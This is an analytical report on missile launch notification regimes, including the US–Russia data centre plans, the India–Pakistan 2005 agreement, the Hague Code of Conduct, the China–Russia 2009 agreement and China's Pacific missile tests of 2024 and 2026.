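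Shared warning data help when a notice fails, because the other side's sensors detect the launch whether or not anyone forwarded the message. With access to these data, an officer in Moscow who saw an unexplained rocket over the Norwegian Sea could check where American sensors had located the launch. A launch from a known research range would be much less worrying than one from open water.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC)* describes an earlier, temporary centre that the two countries ran together in Colorado Springs over the New Year of 2000, when people feared that computers would misread the date. The permanent Joint Data Exchange Center was to build on that experience.

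The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) is the text that the two governments signed in Moscow on 4 June 2000. Each side would report launches that its satellites and radars had detected, in close to real time if possible and without revealing which sensor had supplied the data. A report on a missile would give the time of launch to the minute, the place, the general type, the heading, the expected place and time of impact, and whether there was one missile or several. The exchange would expand in three phases:

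| Phase | Launches that each side would report |
|---|---|
| I | American and Russian ICBMs and SLBMs and, with rare exceptions, space launch vehicles |
| II | In addition, other American and Russian ballistic missiles with a range above 1,500 km or a peak altitude above 500 km |
| III | In addition, other countries' ballistic missiles with a range or peak altitude above 500 km, if they would fly over or land in American or Russian territory; some of their space launches; and any of their launches that might confuse the other side's warning system |

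The altitude threshold exists because a missile fired steeply may climb high enough for distant radars to detect it while covering little ground. Norway's rocket reached about three times that altitude. Even so, the centre would probably not have had to report a repeat of the 1995 launch before Phase III. The rocket was heading for the Pole, not over Russia, so the duty would have depended on American officers judging that it might confuse the Russians. However, the two sides might have counted the rocket as American because NASA took part in the project, in which case Phase II would have covered it.

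Alberque and colleagues give the planned staff as 16 Americans and 19 Russians, with 62 more Russians in support. An American and a Russian with equal rights were to head the centre, which would operate day and night on a plot of just under a hectare in Moscow.

Podvig doubted that the centre would make accidents less likely. If Russian radar showed an approaching missile and the American officers in the same building reported nothing, the Russian officers might conclude that their radar was faulty or that the Americans were hiding an attack. They could resolve this quickly in calm times, but in a crisis the reassurance would come from the suspected attacker, and the centre might add to the confusion. Podvig also objected to upgrading Russia's own sensors, because operators who had learned to distrust an old system might believe a false alarm from a new one.

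This is a serious objection to relying on the centre in a crisis, but it doesn't account for what the staff could learn before one. After some years of working side by side, they would know how often the two systems gave different readings, and why. The memorandum made resolving "ambiguous situations" one of the centre's main tasks but left the procedures to a joint commission, so whether Podvig's worry was justified would have depended on those procedures.

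### The launch notices of December 2000

On 16 December 2000, in Brussels, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and Russian Foreign Minister Igor Ivanov signed a second memorandum, on notices before and after launches. *U.S., Russia Sign Missile- and Space-Launch Notification Deal* (Bleek, 2001) reported that a Pentagon official named the 1995 alarm as one of the main motives for the agreement.

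The memorandum covered ballistic missiles with a range or maximum altitude above 500 km, according to an American official who worked on the negotiations. Alberque and colleagues write that a missile had to exceed both figures, which would have excluded steep tests over short distances. Governments could exempt missiles fired in combat. They would normally announce space launches too, but could make exceptions for reasons such as national security. They could also choose whether to give notice of satellites brought down from orbit and of experiments that might disturb early-warning radars.

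Each launch would have a window of four days, so Norway's 27-day period would not have been acceptable. The notice had to arrive at least 24 hours and at most 30 days before the window opened, and the launching side could extend the window with an hour's notice. After the launch, the launching side had 48 hours to confirm that it had taken place.

The 1988 agreement requires no report after a launch, so a government whose sensors have detected nothing may not know whether the other side cancelled the test or the sensors missed it. A message two days after a launch is too late to prevent a false alarm, but regular confirmations would let both sides compare their records and find lost notices while relations were calm.

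### Why neither arrangement began

The centre was supposed to open in June 2001 but never did, partly because the two governments signed the memorandum without agreeing on who would be liable for damage or how Russia would apply taxes and customs duties to the project. Article 15 of the text published by the White House barred construction until agreements on liability were in force. Each side was to pay half the cost, and Public Papers of the Presidents' *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Funding Procedures* (2000) made every payment depend on the availability of funds.

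The talks stalled in 2001, after George W. Bush succeeded Clinton. Alberque and colleagues write that Bush gave missile defence priority over joint risk reduction, while disputes over funding, liability and tax continued. Russia refused to carry out the December memorandum as long as the United States kept developing missile defences with NATO in Europe. The plans for the centre also involved missile defence, since the two sides were to consider in Phase II whether to report launches of interceptors that hit targets above the Earth's surface.

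The practical disputes probably did less harm to the project than missile defence did. A centre with fewer than a hundred staff was a small expense for two nuclear powers, and governments with a strong reason to open it could have settled the tax question. Still, the unsettled questions made it easy to let the project stall, because nobody had to announce that it was over.

Bush raised the problem with Vladimir Putin in April 2008, saying he was worried that test launches could cause misunderstandings leading to nuclear war. Both men were optimistic about finding a solution, but there is no evidence that they found one. The Obama administration continued to negotiate on the centre, but the two governments abandoned the effort after Russia violated the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

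### The 2005 agreement between India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In February 1999, they agreed at Lahore to negotiate several measures to reduce the risk of war, including advance notice of ballistic missile tests. India presented a draft in June 2004, and the two governments reached an agreement on 3 October 2005.

The agreement requires at least 72 hours' notice before a five-day launch window opens for any test of a surface-to-surface ballistic missile from land or sea. Alberque and colleagues explain that the notices pass between each country's foreign ministry and the other's high commission (an embassy between Commonwealth countries). The launching country must also issue public warnings to airmen and mariners for each test. The agreement initially ran for five years and renews automatically unless one side gives notice of withdrawal.

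The diplomatic route resembles the one that failed in 1995, when Norway gave its letter to embassies and relied on them and on the ministries at home to inform the armed forces. The 72 hours' notice presumably helps, since it leaves more time for forwarding than the 24 hours that the risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow have. But the notice still has to pass through a civilian ministry before it reaches the officers who watch the radar.

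Unlike the American and Russian arrangements, the agreement also restricts where tests may take place. Neither country may have a test launch site within 40 km of the international boundary or the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. A test missile may not cross either line or fly within 40 km of it, and must come down at least 75 km away. These rules are useful even if a notice goes missing. A radar officer who sees a ballistic missile flying well inside India has some reason to think it is a test, while one approaching the border cannot be a permitted test, even if India gave notice.

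The agreement has large gaps. It excludes all cruise missiles, which fly under power through the atmosphere, as well as surface-to-air and anti-satellite missiles. It covers submarine-launched missiles only when they are tested from land or from a surfaced submarine. It also allows several launches in one window, which Alberque and colleagues think could raise fears that a test is cover for an attack. China, Pakistan's ally, sends India no launch notices under any arrangement.

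In interviews between 2022 and 2025, officials in New Delhi and Islamabad told Alberque and colleagues that the other side had failed to announce some launches. Alberque and colleagues describe compliance as spotty. Interviews with officials of two rival governments are not strong evidence about particular launches, and some of the complaints concern submarine-launched missiles, which would not have required a notice if tested from a submerged submarine. Still, complaints from both sides make it hard to believe that the system works smoothly.

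India and Pakistan fought again in May 2025. The agreement covers flight tests, so it did not require notice of missiles fired in combat. The general complaints from the interviews do not show whether the two governments kept announcing their tests during and after the fighting. They have kept up another exchange through several crises. Every year since 1992, they have given each other the coordinates of their nuclear facilities under an agreement not to attack those facilities.

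### The BrahMos accident

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile, which flew more than 100 km into Pakistani airspace and crashed. Alberque and colleagues call this one of the most serious recent crises between the two countries.

India's 2022 launch appears in the same passage as the complaints about compliance, but India had not broken the 2005 agreement. The agreement does not cover cruise missiles, and the rule that tests must stay 40 km from the border applies only to ballistic ones. Even if the agreement had covered cruise missiles, India could not have given 72 hours' notice of a launch that nobody had planned.

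However, India could have telephoned Pakistan. The two armies' directors general of military operations have had a hotline since 1971 or possibly earlier, and in 2005 the two governments also agreed on a line between their foreign ministries to reduce nuclear risks. India used neither to alert Pakistan, and first publicly acknowledged the launch about 48 hours later.

A call would probably have come too late to influence what Pakistani officers did during the flight, because a supersonic missile covers 100 km in a few minutes. But it could have helped immediately afterwards, when Pakistan needed to know that the launch was an accident, that the missile carried no nuclear warhead and that no others were coming. Instead, Pakistan's leaders had two days to form their own explanations, and some of them still maintain that India launched the missile deliberately, as a provocation or a test.

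India's reasons for not calling are unclear. Officials may have wanted to find out what had happened before admitting anything, and calling a rival's army headquarters to report a mistake is embarrassing. But establishing that a missile was missing should not have taken two days. The two countries signed an agreement on accidents in 2007, but it concerns nuclear weapons, and the BrahMos is a conventional missile. Using the hotline was therefore optional, and the people who had to decide whether to use it had the most reason to avoid it.

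The two failures need different remedies. Norway had planned and announced its launch, and the alarm would probably not have happened if the Olenegorsk radar crew had received a copy of the letter and a message on the morning of the launch. An accident like India's can only be reported afterwards. The requirement to report it would have to begin when someone discovers the launch, and the officer on duty would need permission to make the call before anyone knows the cause.

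## The Hague Code of Conduct

Neither the 1988 agreement nor the one between India and Pakistan would have covered Norway's research rocket. The 2002 Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation is open to every state and covers space rockets as well as missiles. It was meant mainly to stop missiles from spreading to more countries, and launch notices were one of several measures.

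### From export controls to a code

In 1987 the G7 set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), whose members restrict exports of missiles and the technology for making them. Van Diepen (2022), in *Origins and Development of the Hague Code of Conduct*, credits the regime with helping to end Argentina's Condor missile programme and with stalling Libya's. He oversaw missile nonproliferation policy at the State Department for 15 years and may rate the regime generously, but he also acknowledges that export controls fail when a buyer can find a supplier outside the group. North Korea, for example, copied Soviet-built Scud missiles obtained from Egypt, then sold the means of producing them to Egypt, Iran, Pakistan and Syria.

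In August 1998 North Korea launched a Taepo Dong-1 rocket over Japan. Over the next year, several European members of the MTCR looked for ways to reduce the demand for missiles as well as the supply. Their ideas included launch notices, verification and a British proposal for a politically binding code of conduct. The United States had considered such ideas unrealistic, but it stopped opposing them around mid-1999.

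At the G8 summit in Cologne in June 1999, Russian President Boris Yeltsin proposed a more ambitious plan, a Global Control System for missiles. According to Alberque and colleagues, its members would have announced all space launches and all launches of missiles with a range or peak altitude above 500 km. An international monitoring centre would have detected launches and sent the data to every member, and members in good standing would have received security assurances. Russia presented the plan as an alternative to missile defence, a month after the US Congress had voted for a national missile defence system.

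Experts from 46 countries met in Moscow in March 2000 to discuss the plan and gave it a lukewarm response. Alberque and colleagues think it probably failed because of its complexity, the quarrel over missile defence, and the poor prospects of agreement on the centre and the assurances. But the plan had one clear advantage over a code for preventing false alarms, because the centre would have told states whether a launch took place as announced. Most states cannot tell this themselves because they have no early-warning satellites.

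In July 2000 the American and Russian presidents agreed to work on a mechanism that would combine the Russian plan with the proposed code. MTCR members produced a first draft of the code that October and then opened the talks to other states. Eighty-six countries attended a meeting in Paris in February 2002, and 96 attended one in Madrid in June. NTI's *Hague Code of Conduct (HCOC)* records how the wording softened, with "obligations" becoming "general measures" and "incentives" for giving up missiles becoming "cooperation". Delegates also discussed banning military ballistic missiles and including cruise missiles, but the final text did neither. It provided for launch notices but not for a monitoring centre or security assurances.

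The Code took effect in The Hague on 25 November 2002 with 93 subscribing states. Van Diepen writes that its drafters avoided a treaty because it would have needed formal verification, which is hard to negotiate, and ratification, which might have been hard to obtain. They also wanted promises that every country could keep, whether or not it had missiles. These choices explain why the work took only three years and why the Code requires little of its subscribers.

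### What subscribing states promise

The Code's text is about two pages long. It appears in *Key documents about the HCoC*, a collection by the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique, a French research institute that the European Union pays to promote the Code.

Subscribing states promise to exercise "maximum possible restraint" in developing, testing and deploying ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to reduce their stocks of these missiles "where possible". They must be careful about helping other countries' space launch programmes, which can conceal work on missiles. They also agree to ratify or otherwise abide by three UN space treaties. One of these, the Registration Convention, records objects after they reach space but provides no warning before a launch.

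The promise of restraint has little effect on a state that thinks it needs more missiles. John Bolton, then the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the conference in The Hague that the United States did not regard this promise as limiting any step its security required. He said other countries read it the same way, according to the U.S. Embassy in Tokyo's *U.S. Confident in Future Potential of Missile Code of Conduct*.

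The transparency measures are more specific. Each year, a subscribing state outlines its policies on ballistic missiles and space launch vehicles and reports how many of each general class it launched in the previous year. The drafters asked for policies rather than programmes so that states without missiles would also have something to declare. States may also invite foreign observers to their launch sites, and a few have. Norway opened the Andøya range to observers in 2004, nine years after a rocket launched there set off the false alarm. Japan followed in 2005, and France showed visitors its space centre in French Guiana in 2011 and 2022.

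Subscribing states also promise to exchange notices before they launch or test ballistic missiles and space launch vehicles. A notice "should include such information as" the generic class of the missile or rocket, the planned launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. The differences from the 1988 agreement are considerable:

| | 1988 agreement | Hague Code |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | The other party | All subscribing states |
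| Space rockets | Only converted ICBMs and SLBMs | All space launch vehicles |
| Minimum notice | 24 hours | None |
| Launch window | Four days | No limit |
| Type of missile or rocket | Not required | Generic class |
| Where it will come down | Coordinates of the impact area | Planned direction only |

A radar crew can learn from the generic class whether to expect a satellite launcher or an ICBM, which they cannot learn from the 1988 notice. But a direction is much less useful than an impact area. If an officer knows only that a missile will fly north-east, the notice may match both a test into the ocean and a flight towards a city beyond it.

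### How a notice travels

If Japan plans to launch a satellite from its Tanegashima space centre, a Japanese official enters the notice on a restricted website run by the Austrian foreign ministry, which serves as the Code's "Immediate Central Contact". *The HCoC and Strategic Risk Reduction* (Maitre, 2023) describes a form with a serial number and fields for the class, area, window and direction, whether there will be one launch or several, and any other information Japan wants to add. All the other subscribing states can read the notice immediately, but China and North Korea, two of Japan's nearest neighbours, cannot because they have not subscribed.

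One entry on a website replaces more than a hundred diplomatic letters. It also makes a mix-up like the one Norway's letter may have caused in 1995 less likely, because a notice on this website is plainly about a missile or a rocket. But someone in each capital still has to see the notice and pass it to the officers who watch the radar. Maitre recommends that states forward the notices to offices that work around the clock, like the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. The Code does not specify what a government should do with a notice it receives.

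### What the Code leaves open

The Code sets no deadline for launch notices. States may post one a month or an hour before a launch, although the secretariat and other subscribing states encourage early notice.

The Code does not define a ballistic missile. Maitre reports that some states ignore missiles with a range below 500 km, and that states also differ in how they treat sounding rockets, the research rockets that carry instruments to high altitude and fall back without entering orbit. The Norwegian rocket that alarmed Russia was a sounding rocket. Norway and Russia both subscribe to the Code, but it is unclear from the text whether Norway would have to announce the same launch today.

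The Code does not cover cruise missiles, although several countries have built ones that can carry nuclear warheads. Like the 2005 agreement, it would therefore not require notice of a BrahMos test. Alberque and colleagues report that the United States refused proposals to include cruise missiles.

The Code has no inspectors or penalties, and subscribing states have no agreed way to verify each other's declarations or notices. It calls for a voluntary procedure for settling questions about them, but left the details to later meetings. A country such as Ghana has to take the notices on trust because it lacks the satellites that the United States and Russia can use to check them.

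Everything states send through the Code is confidential among them. *Russia Halts Missile Launch Notices*, in Arms Control Today, cites officials who discussed Russia's suspension of notices in 2008 but would not give their names because of this rule. Secrecy probably makes some governments more willing to describe their missiles, but it also prevents outsiders from counting the notices or comparing them with known launches.

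Because of these gaps, a missing notice is much weaker grounds for alarm under the Code than under the 1988 agreement. The launching state may have decided that its missile was too small to count, or posted the notice late. A notice that does arrive can still reassure an officer.

### American and Russian notices

The United States, which had the largest space programme, sent no launch notices during the Code's first seven years. In 2002 Bolton said that American notices would follow the launch notification system that Washington was then negotiating with Moscow, which the two governments had agreed on in their memorandum of December 2000. He also reserved the right to launch without notice in wartime. The bilateral system never started, so the United States sent only annual declarations through the Code.

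Russia began sending notices in 2004 and stopped on 1 January 2008. Foreign officials told Arms Control Today that Russia had two reasons for stopping. Other subscribing states had rejected its proposal to make the declarations and notices more optional, which Moscow said might attract countries such as Brazil, China, India, Iran and Pakistan. Russia also objected that some subscribing states sent no notices. Its foreign ministry complained that many "chronically" failed to meet their commitments, according to Fox News' *US agrees to notify other nations before launching ballistic missiles, satellites*.

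The second complaint was fair. Russia had been announcing its launches to more than a hundred governments while the United States announced none, and Washington's excuse depended on a system whose prospects were getting worse. The suspension probably did little harm to American and Russian security, since the two countries still notified each other of ICBM and SLBM launches under the 1988 agreement. It did more harm to the Code, because two of its largest missile powers were now ignoring its most practical requirement. In 2009 the missile specialist Dennis Gormley criticised both countries for doing so little to carry out such modest duties. France, Japan, Norway, Ukraine and the United Kingdom had sent notices, and two foreign officials expected such states to continue.

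The United States changed its position in May 2010. In a note that Austria forwarded to the other subscribing states on 7 May, it promised notices of commercial and NASA space launches and of "the majority of" its ICBM and SLBM launches. The Moscow Times' *US Agrees to Announce Missile Launches* pointed out that the note did not specify which launches were exempt. The wording also left out non-NASA military space launches, such as those of spy satellites. According to Alberque and colleagues, the notices began in June. Collina's *Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification* (2010) reported that Washington hoped Russia would resume its own notices.

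It is harder to establish whether Russia resumed its notices. In August 2026, the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique stated in *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* that the United States and Russia have been fulfilling the 1988 agreement "alongside their HCoC obligations". That implies Russia did resume, but the institute gives neither a date nor a number. Its work for the EU brings it close to the people who run the Code, so it is well placed to know but also has a reason to present the Code favourably. Alberque and colleagues call compliance "spotty" and conclude that nobody can assess either country's record since 2010 from open sources. Russia has at least stayed in the Code. Brockmann notes in *Arms control, non-proliferation and use of missiles* that it was still attending meetings in 2023, the year it suspended New START.

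### The figures on compliance

The published figures cover annual declarations, not launch notices. Maitre and Meyzonnade (2022) report in *The HCoC at Twenty* that only about a third of subscribing states submitted declarations in 2005, but more than two thirds did a few years later. Russia's complaint that about half were failing to submit them would fall between these two figures.

Much of the increase came from states that had nothing to report. Subscribing states had introduced a "Nil Form", a short declaration for countries without missiles or space rockets, and a restricted website later made the form easier to submit. The higher figure therefore shows that more governments are taking part, but it is little evidence that they are disclosing more about their missiles.

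Maitre and Meyzonnade call the rate of implementation "perfectly satisfactory" among states that have missiles or space launchers, and say that notices for long-range missile tests and satellite launches have become general practice. They give no percentage for either claim, and their paper was part of the EU-funded project to support the Code, so these statements are weaker evidence than the counts of declarations. Publishing the total number of notices received each year, without names or dates, would settle much of the uncertainty and reveal no military secrets.

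### Members and absentees

The Code has 145 subscribing states as of 2026. Alberque and colleagues give both 145 and 154, probably because of a digit transposition. NTI's page gives 146 in its summary, but its chronology ends with Qatar joining as the 145th in March 2024. The Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique still gave 145 in August 2026.

A government joins the Code by sending a diplomatic note to Vienna, and pays nothing. The institute's *Welcome Package for Outreach Events* (2024) assures governments that the Code places no constraint on future missile or space programmes and offers them access to information about other countries' launches. This offer is attractive to a state with no missiles, which gives up nothing by joining, but a state with a secret missile programme has more to lose.

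The pattern of membership fits that difference. By Brockmann's count in August 2023, all 48 European states and 79% of African states had subscribed, but only three of 15 in the Middle East had. Qatar has since become the fourth. Five of the six newest members at the time of the count were African, and the institute's *HCoC Newsletter 6* (2025) describes ballistic missile programmes in Africa as limited. The main exception is India, which already had nuclear-armed missiles when it joined in June 2016.

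Brazil, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and Syria have not joined the Code. China, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan all have nuclear weapons, so the Code includes only five of the nine nuclear-armed states.

Iran has given the clearest reason for staying out. In 2008 it voted against a UN resolution supporting the Code, objecting that governments had negotiated it outside the United Nations and without all the interested countries. The complaint is partly justified. MTCR members wrote the first draft among themselves, and critics already saw the MTCR as a cartel that protected the Western lead in missile technology. But the later meetings were open, and Iran took an active part in the one in Paris before deciding at the last minute not to go to Madrid. China, India, Israel and Pakistan did go. Iran's objection to the procedure may be sincere, but a country with a large missile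 programme would also have reasons to dislike the contents. China prefers to decide case by case whom to notify.

### The argument over the Code's value

Supporters argue that the Code has made launch notices a normal expectation. Héau and Maitre, in *The golden decade of non-proliferation*, say that it turned a practice between Washington and Moscow into a nearly universal one. The UN General Assembly has adopted ten resolutions supporting the Code since 2004. In 2020 the vote was 176 to 1, with 10 abstentions, when the Code had 143 subscribing states, so more than 30 governments must have voted to support a code they had not joined. Voting for a resolution requires little of a government, and the difference between the two totals suggests that many governments approve of the Code but feel no urgency about joining it.

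The American change of policy in 2010 is better evidence. For years the United States had insisted on finishing its bilateral system with Russia first, but it then started sending notices without waiting. It may have done so mainly to bring Russia back, but it needed to only because Russia could point to a written promise that the United States had not kept. The Code's wording has also become a standard that governments can cite. When the United States and 40 other countries called for launch notices in August 2026, they asked for the same four items as the Code and added a requirement of at least 24 hours' notice.

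Critics reply that the Code does least where a misread launch would be most dangerous. Mark Smith (2003), in *Preparing the Ground for Modest Steps*, observed that no country with significant missile forces had joined from outside the MTCR. India has since subscribed, which weakens that criticism but doesn't remove it. The United States and China both have ICBMs, but the Code gives neither any notice of the other's tests. It also provides no notice between the two Koreas or between Israel and Iran. The Code adds less for the United States and Russia, and for India and Pakistan, because each pair has its own agreements with firmer rules.

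In 2002, Bolton said he was not concerned about the states that stayed out of the Code, because it was better to know who was really prepared to live under its terms. That reasoning makes sense if the aim is to identify governments that might spread missiles. It does little to help a radar officer, who most needs notices from the governments least willing to send them.

A stronger reply is that some dangerous launches come from countries with no bilateral agreement to give notice. France and Britain have submarine-launched nuclear missiles, but their agreements with Moscow don't require them to give it notice of launches. Both have sent notices through the Code, which Russia can read. The same applies to Norwegian, Japanese and Indian space rockets. A launch by such a country caused the 1995 alarm. The Code is therefore useful between subscribing states that distrust each other but have never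 negotiated a separate agreement on launch notices, although it does nothing about states that haven't subscribed.

The war in Ukraine points to another limit of the Code. Russia and Ukraine both subscribe to it, yet Russia has fired large numbers of ballistic missiles at Ukraine. No one seriously expects Russia to announce these attacks, because notifying 144 other governments, including the target, would defeat their purpose. But subscribers also promise restraint, which was supposed to be more central to the Code than the notices, and that promise has not visibly changed Russia's behavior.

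### Reform proposals and recent meetings

Most proposals for reform try to fill the gaps in the text. Maitre wants subscribing states to define broadly which missiles and rockets need a notice, and to consider adding certain cruise missiles. She accepts that announcing every cruise missile test may not make sense. Alberque and colleagues also recommend including cruise missiles and improving compliance. Agreeing on the definition would be a better first step than adding cruise missiles, since subscribing states already agree that the Code covers ballistic missiles and would only have to decide which ones. A fixed deadline of 24 hours should also be fairly easy for governments that called for one in August 2026.

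The subscribing states have adopted none of these changes. They make every decision by consensus of those present, so a single objection can stop an amendment. Brockmann found no sign in 2023 that the discussion of cruise missiles had advanced. The states could not agree on a public statement in 2022 or 2023, and in both years at least one state, which observers believe was Russia, also stopped the chair from issuing a summary.

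Chile handed the chair to Uruguay at the annual meeting in Vienna on 4 and 5 June 2025. The 25th meeting, on 28 and 29 May 2026, went better than those of 2022 and 2023. According to the institute's *Jordan takes over the Chairmanship of the HCoC* (2026), subscribing states adopted a press release that expressed deep concern about the spread and use of ballistic missiles in several conflicts. The EU separately condemned Russia's missile strikes on Ukraine. The meeting also created a "Troika" of the outgoing, current and next chairs (Uruguay, Jordan and Ghana). This should help because a one-year chair has little time to build support for a change. But agreeing on a press release is a modest achievement, and the Troika does not change the consensus rule.

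The EU still funds efforts to expand the Code, and on 15 December 2025 it adopted its sixth decision since 2008 in support of it. That decision, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision in support of the Hague Code of Conduct* (2025), provides about €1.1 million over 36 months for the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique to promote membership and full implementation. Only two states have subscribed since February 2020. Helping existing members forward notices to their warning centres might now do more to prevent a false alarm than persuading another state without missiles to join.

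## China's notices to Russia and its missile tests in the Pacific

China has not joined the Hague Code, but a 2009 agreement requires it to tell Russia about many of its missile launches in advance. China has avoided negotiating a similar agreement with the United States. When it tests a missile over the Pacific, it decides each time which governments to tell and how far in advance.

### The 2009 agreement with Russia

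Russia wanted the agreement because China was testing missiles in its direction. According to Alberque and colleagues, most Chinese ICBM tests flew north or north-east, and China disclosed little about its missile programme. In April 2008, George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin discussed both misread launches and this secrecy. Putin said that his foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was working hard on a notification agreement with China. Russia and China signed it in Beijing on 13 October 2009.

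China and Russia had already agreed in 1994 on warnings for missile tests at sea. Either side could declare a temporary danger area outside territorial waters, and the other had to keep its ships and aircraft out. Those warnings did not cover missiles flying over land towards Siberia.

The 2009 agreement covers ballistic missiles with a range above 2,000 km, but only when they fly roughly towards the other country. China must announce launches to the west, north-west, north and north-east, and Russia must announce launches to the east, north-east, south and south-east. The agreement also covers space launch vehicles, including those that other countries launch from Chinese or Russian territory.

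Its terms are more detailed than those of the 1988 agreement between Washington and Moscow:

| | 1988 agreement | 2009 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | ICBMs and SLBMs, in any direction | Range above 2,000 km, in the listed directions |
| Notice before launch | At least 24 hours | Between 24 hours and 30 days |
| How long a notice is valid | Four days | 14 days |
| Contents | Date, launch area, impact area | Category, date, time, launch area and impact area; for space rockets, the compass heading at launch |
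| Notice after launch | None | Within 48 hours |
| Permitted omissions | None | One launch in the first five years, then two a year |
| Duration | No end date | Ten years, since extended to 16 December 2030 |

Russia obtained much the same time limits from China as it had agreed with the United States in a December 2000 memorandum, which Russia never carried out.

If one side launches several missiles within five minutes of each other, or within an hour, it may send one notice for all of them or a separate notice for each. The notice must list more than one impact area if the missile carries several warheads or several missiles are flying.

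Unusually, China may skip two notices a year, so a Russian officer who detects an unannounced Chinese missile has a possible innocent explanation. This makes a missing notice less alarming, but it also makes the system less informative, and China can use the exemption for the tests it most wants to hide. The exemption applies to notices before a launch, so China would presumably still have to report the launch within 48 hours.

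The preamble to the agreement between China and Russia refers to increasing trust but not to nuclear war. Officials from the two countries must meet at least once a year to discuss how the agreement is working. All notices are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many the two governments have sent or missed. Their decision in December 2020 to extend the agreement suggests that both were reasonably satisfied with it. However, relations between them have been good throughout, and nobody knows how well the agreement would work during a serious dispute.

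Restricting the agreement to certain launch directions made more sense in 2009 than it does now. In 2021 China tested a weapon that travels part of the way round the Earth in orbit and could reach Russia even if China launched it in the opposite direction. China has also resumed testing missiles over the Pacific. Missiles fired into the South Pacific fly roughly south-east, which is not on China's list of directions, so the agreement does not require China to tell Russia about them.

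### The Pacific test of September 2024

On 25 September 2024 the Chinese military's Rocket Force launched an ICBM, probably a DF-31, more than 11,000 km into the South Pacific. China had not fired an ICBM over that ocean since 1980. Between the two tests, it aimed its long-distance tests at targets in western China, often without public notice (Liang 2026, *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific*).

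This time China said it had notified "relevant countries", which Alberque and colleagues list as the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand. French Polynesia, a French territory, said it was disappointed that China had not informed it. Japan issued its own warning about the areas where rocket stages would fall.

Published accounts differ on how much notice China gave. Maloney (2024), in *Pursuing A Missile Pre-Launch Notification Agreement with China as a Risk Reduction*, puts it at 24 hours, while Rodgers, Lin and Li (2026), in *China’s SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification*, say all five countries received less. The difference determines whether China met the usual standard, but it would hardly have mattered to a warning officer, who needs the message before the launch and can use one that arrives 20 hours ahead.

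A Pentagon spokesperson called the notice "a step in the right direction", but Rodgers and colleagues write that all five countries later criticised how China had handled it. Officials in the Pacific objected more to the test itself than to the notice. In papers reported by the Taipei Times (2025), New Zealand's diplomats wrote that they had "again asked China" why it had chosen to end the flight in the South Pacific.

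Alberque and colleagues think China was more open than usual because such tests were rare and because China feared condemnation from its neighbours. The notice brought some benefits. According to Maloney, the United States gave China advance notice when it launched a Minuteman III that November. At the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Chinese diplomats also cited their 2024 notice as evidence of transparency.

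### The submarine test of July 2026

At 12:01 p.m. Beijing time on 6 July 2026, a Chinese nuclear-powered submarine in the South China Sea launched a missile with a dummy warhead. The missile traveled 7,000 to 7,300 km and probably flew over part of the Philippines. According to Rodgers and colleagues, China had never before fired a submarine-launched missile into international waters.

The missile was either a JL-2, which the navy has had for about a decade, or the newer JL-3. The two look too similar to tell apart in photographs. A Taiwanese intelligence official identified it as a JL-2 and said the submarine had surfaced to fire. A JL-2 would have flown nearly its full range, while a JL-3 can probably travel 10,000 km or more and reach most of the continental United States from waters near China.

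Liang puts the impact between Kiribati and Tuvalu. The Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique cites Taiwanese sources that put it about 300 km east of Tonga, but that is more than 8,000 km from the South China Sea, which does not fit the reported distance. The Maritime Executive's *Chinese South Pacific Missile Test Unites Opposition* (2026) estimated the impact area from China's public warnings to mariners.

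The same warnings suggest that China had prepared a second launch that day, from the Bohai Sea in northern China over Japan, and then cancelled it. gCaptain's *China test fires missile into Pacific alarming regional powers* reports that Chinese authorities told Japan's coast guard the day before the test that "space debris" might fall in Japan's exclusive economic zone. This warning would have helped the coast guard keep ships away, but a Japanese radar crew would not have known from it to expect a ballistic missile.

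The length of notice China gave other governments varied widely. Rodgers and colleagues report about 23 hours for Australia and "mere hours" for Japan and the United States. New Zealand's foreign minister, Winston Peters, also said that notice came hours before the launch. Some countries under the flight path received only a telephone call with few details, according to The Maritime Executive. AsiaOne's *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test* (2026) quotes a State Department official who said that the notice to Washington came "only a few hours before the launch" and lacked detail. In Geneva a month later, the American representative said that nobody had received more than two hours' notice, which is hard to reconcile with the figure for Australia. In its published replies, China defends the notices as adequate but does not say when it sent them.

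Two hours' notice could have been enough to prevent a false alarm if officials in Washington forwarded the message promptly. American satellites would have detected the launch within about a minute, and the missile's course would soon have shown that it was heading for the South Pacific. The short notice was a bigger problem for small Pacific states, which have no such satellites and had little time to ask questions or inform their own ships. Short notice also leaves less time to discover that a message has gone astray, as Norway's apparently did in 1995.

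Japan had urged China not to go ahead. Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, called the test destabilising, and Matthew Wale, the prime minister of Solomon Islands, said his country did not want "China, America, anybody" testing in the region. Peters complained that the missile had landed in the South Pacific Nuclear Free Zone, contrary to the "object and intent" of the treaty that created it. But the treaty bans nuclear explosive devices, and this missile carried a dummy warhead (Asia Media Centre, 2026), so Peters would have had trouble showing a breach.

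China called the launch a routine part of annual training. Rodgers and colleagues doubt this because the launch took place on the day Australia and Fiji signed a defence treaty and during a large American-led naval exercise. They infer the political motive mainly from the timing, which could be a coincidence, since exercises and signing ceremonies are often under way in the Pacific. But if the test was partly a message to Australia, earlier notice would not have removed the objection to it. Australia protested even though it received the longest reported notice.

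### The joint statement of August 2026

On 11 August the United States and 40 other countries issued a joint statement at the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva. They asked all states that launch ICBMs, SLBMs or space rockets to give affected states at least 24 hours' notice, including the class of missile or rocket, the launch window, the launch area and the direction. They also asked for clear public warnings to airmen and mariners, including in the expected impact areas. They did not name China, but they complained that recent tests in the Pacific "did not follow the standard practices adopted by most states".

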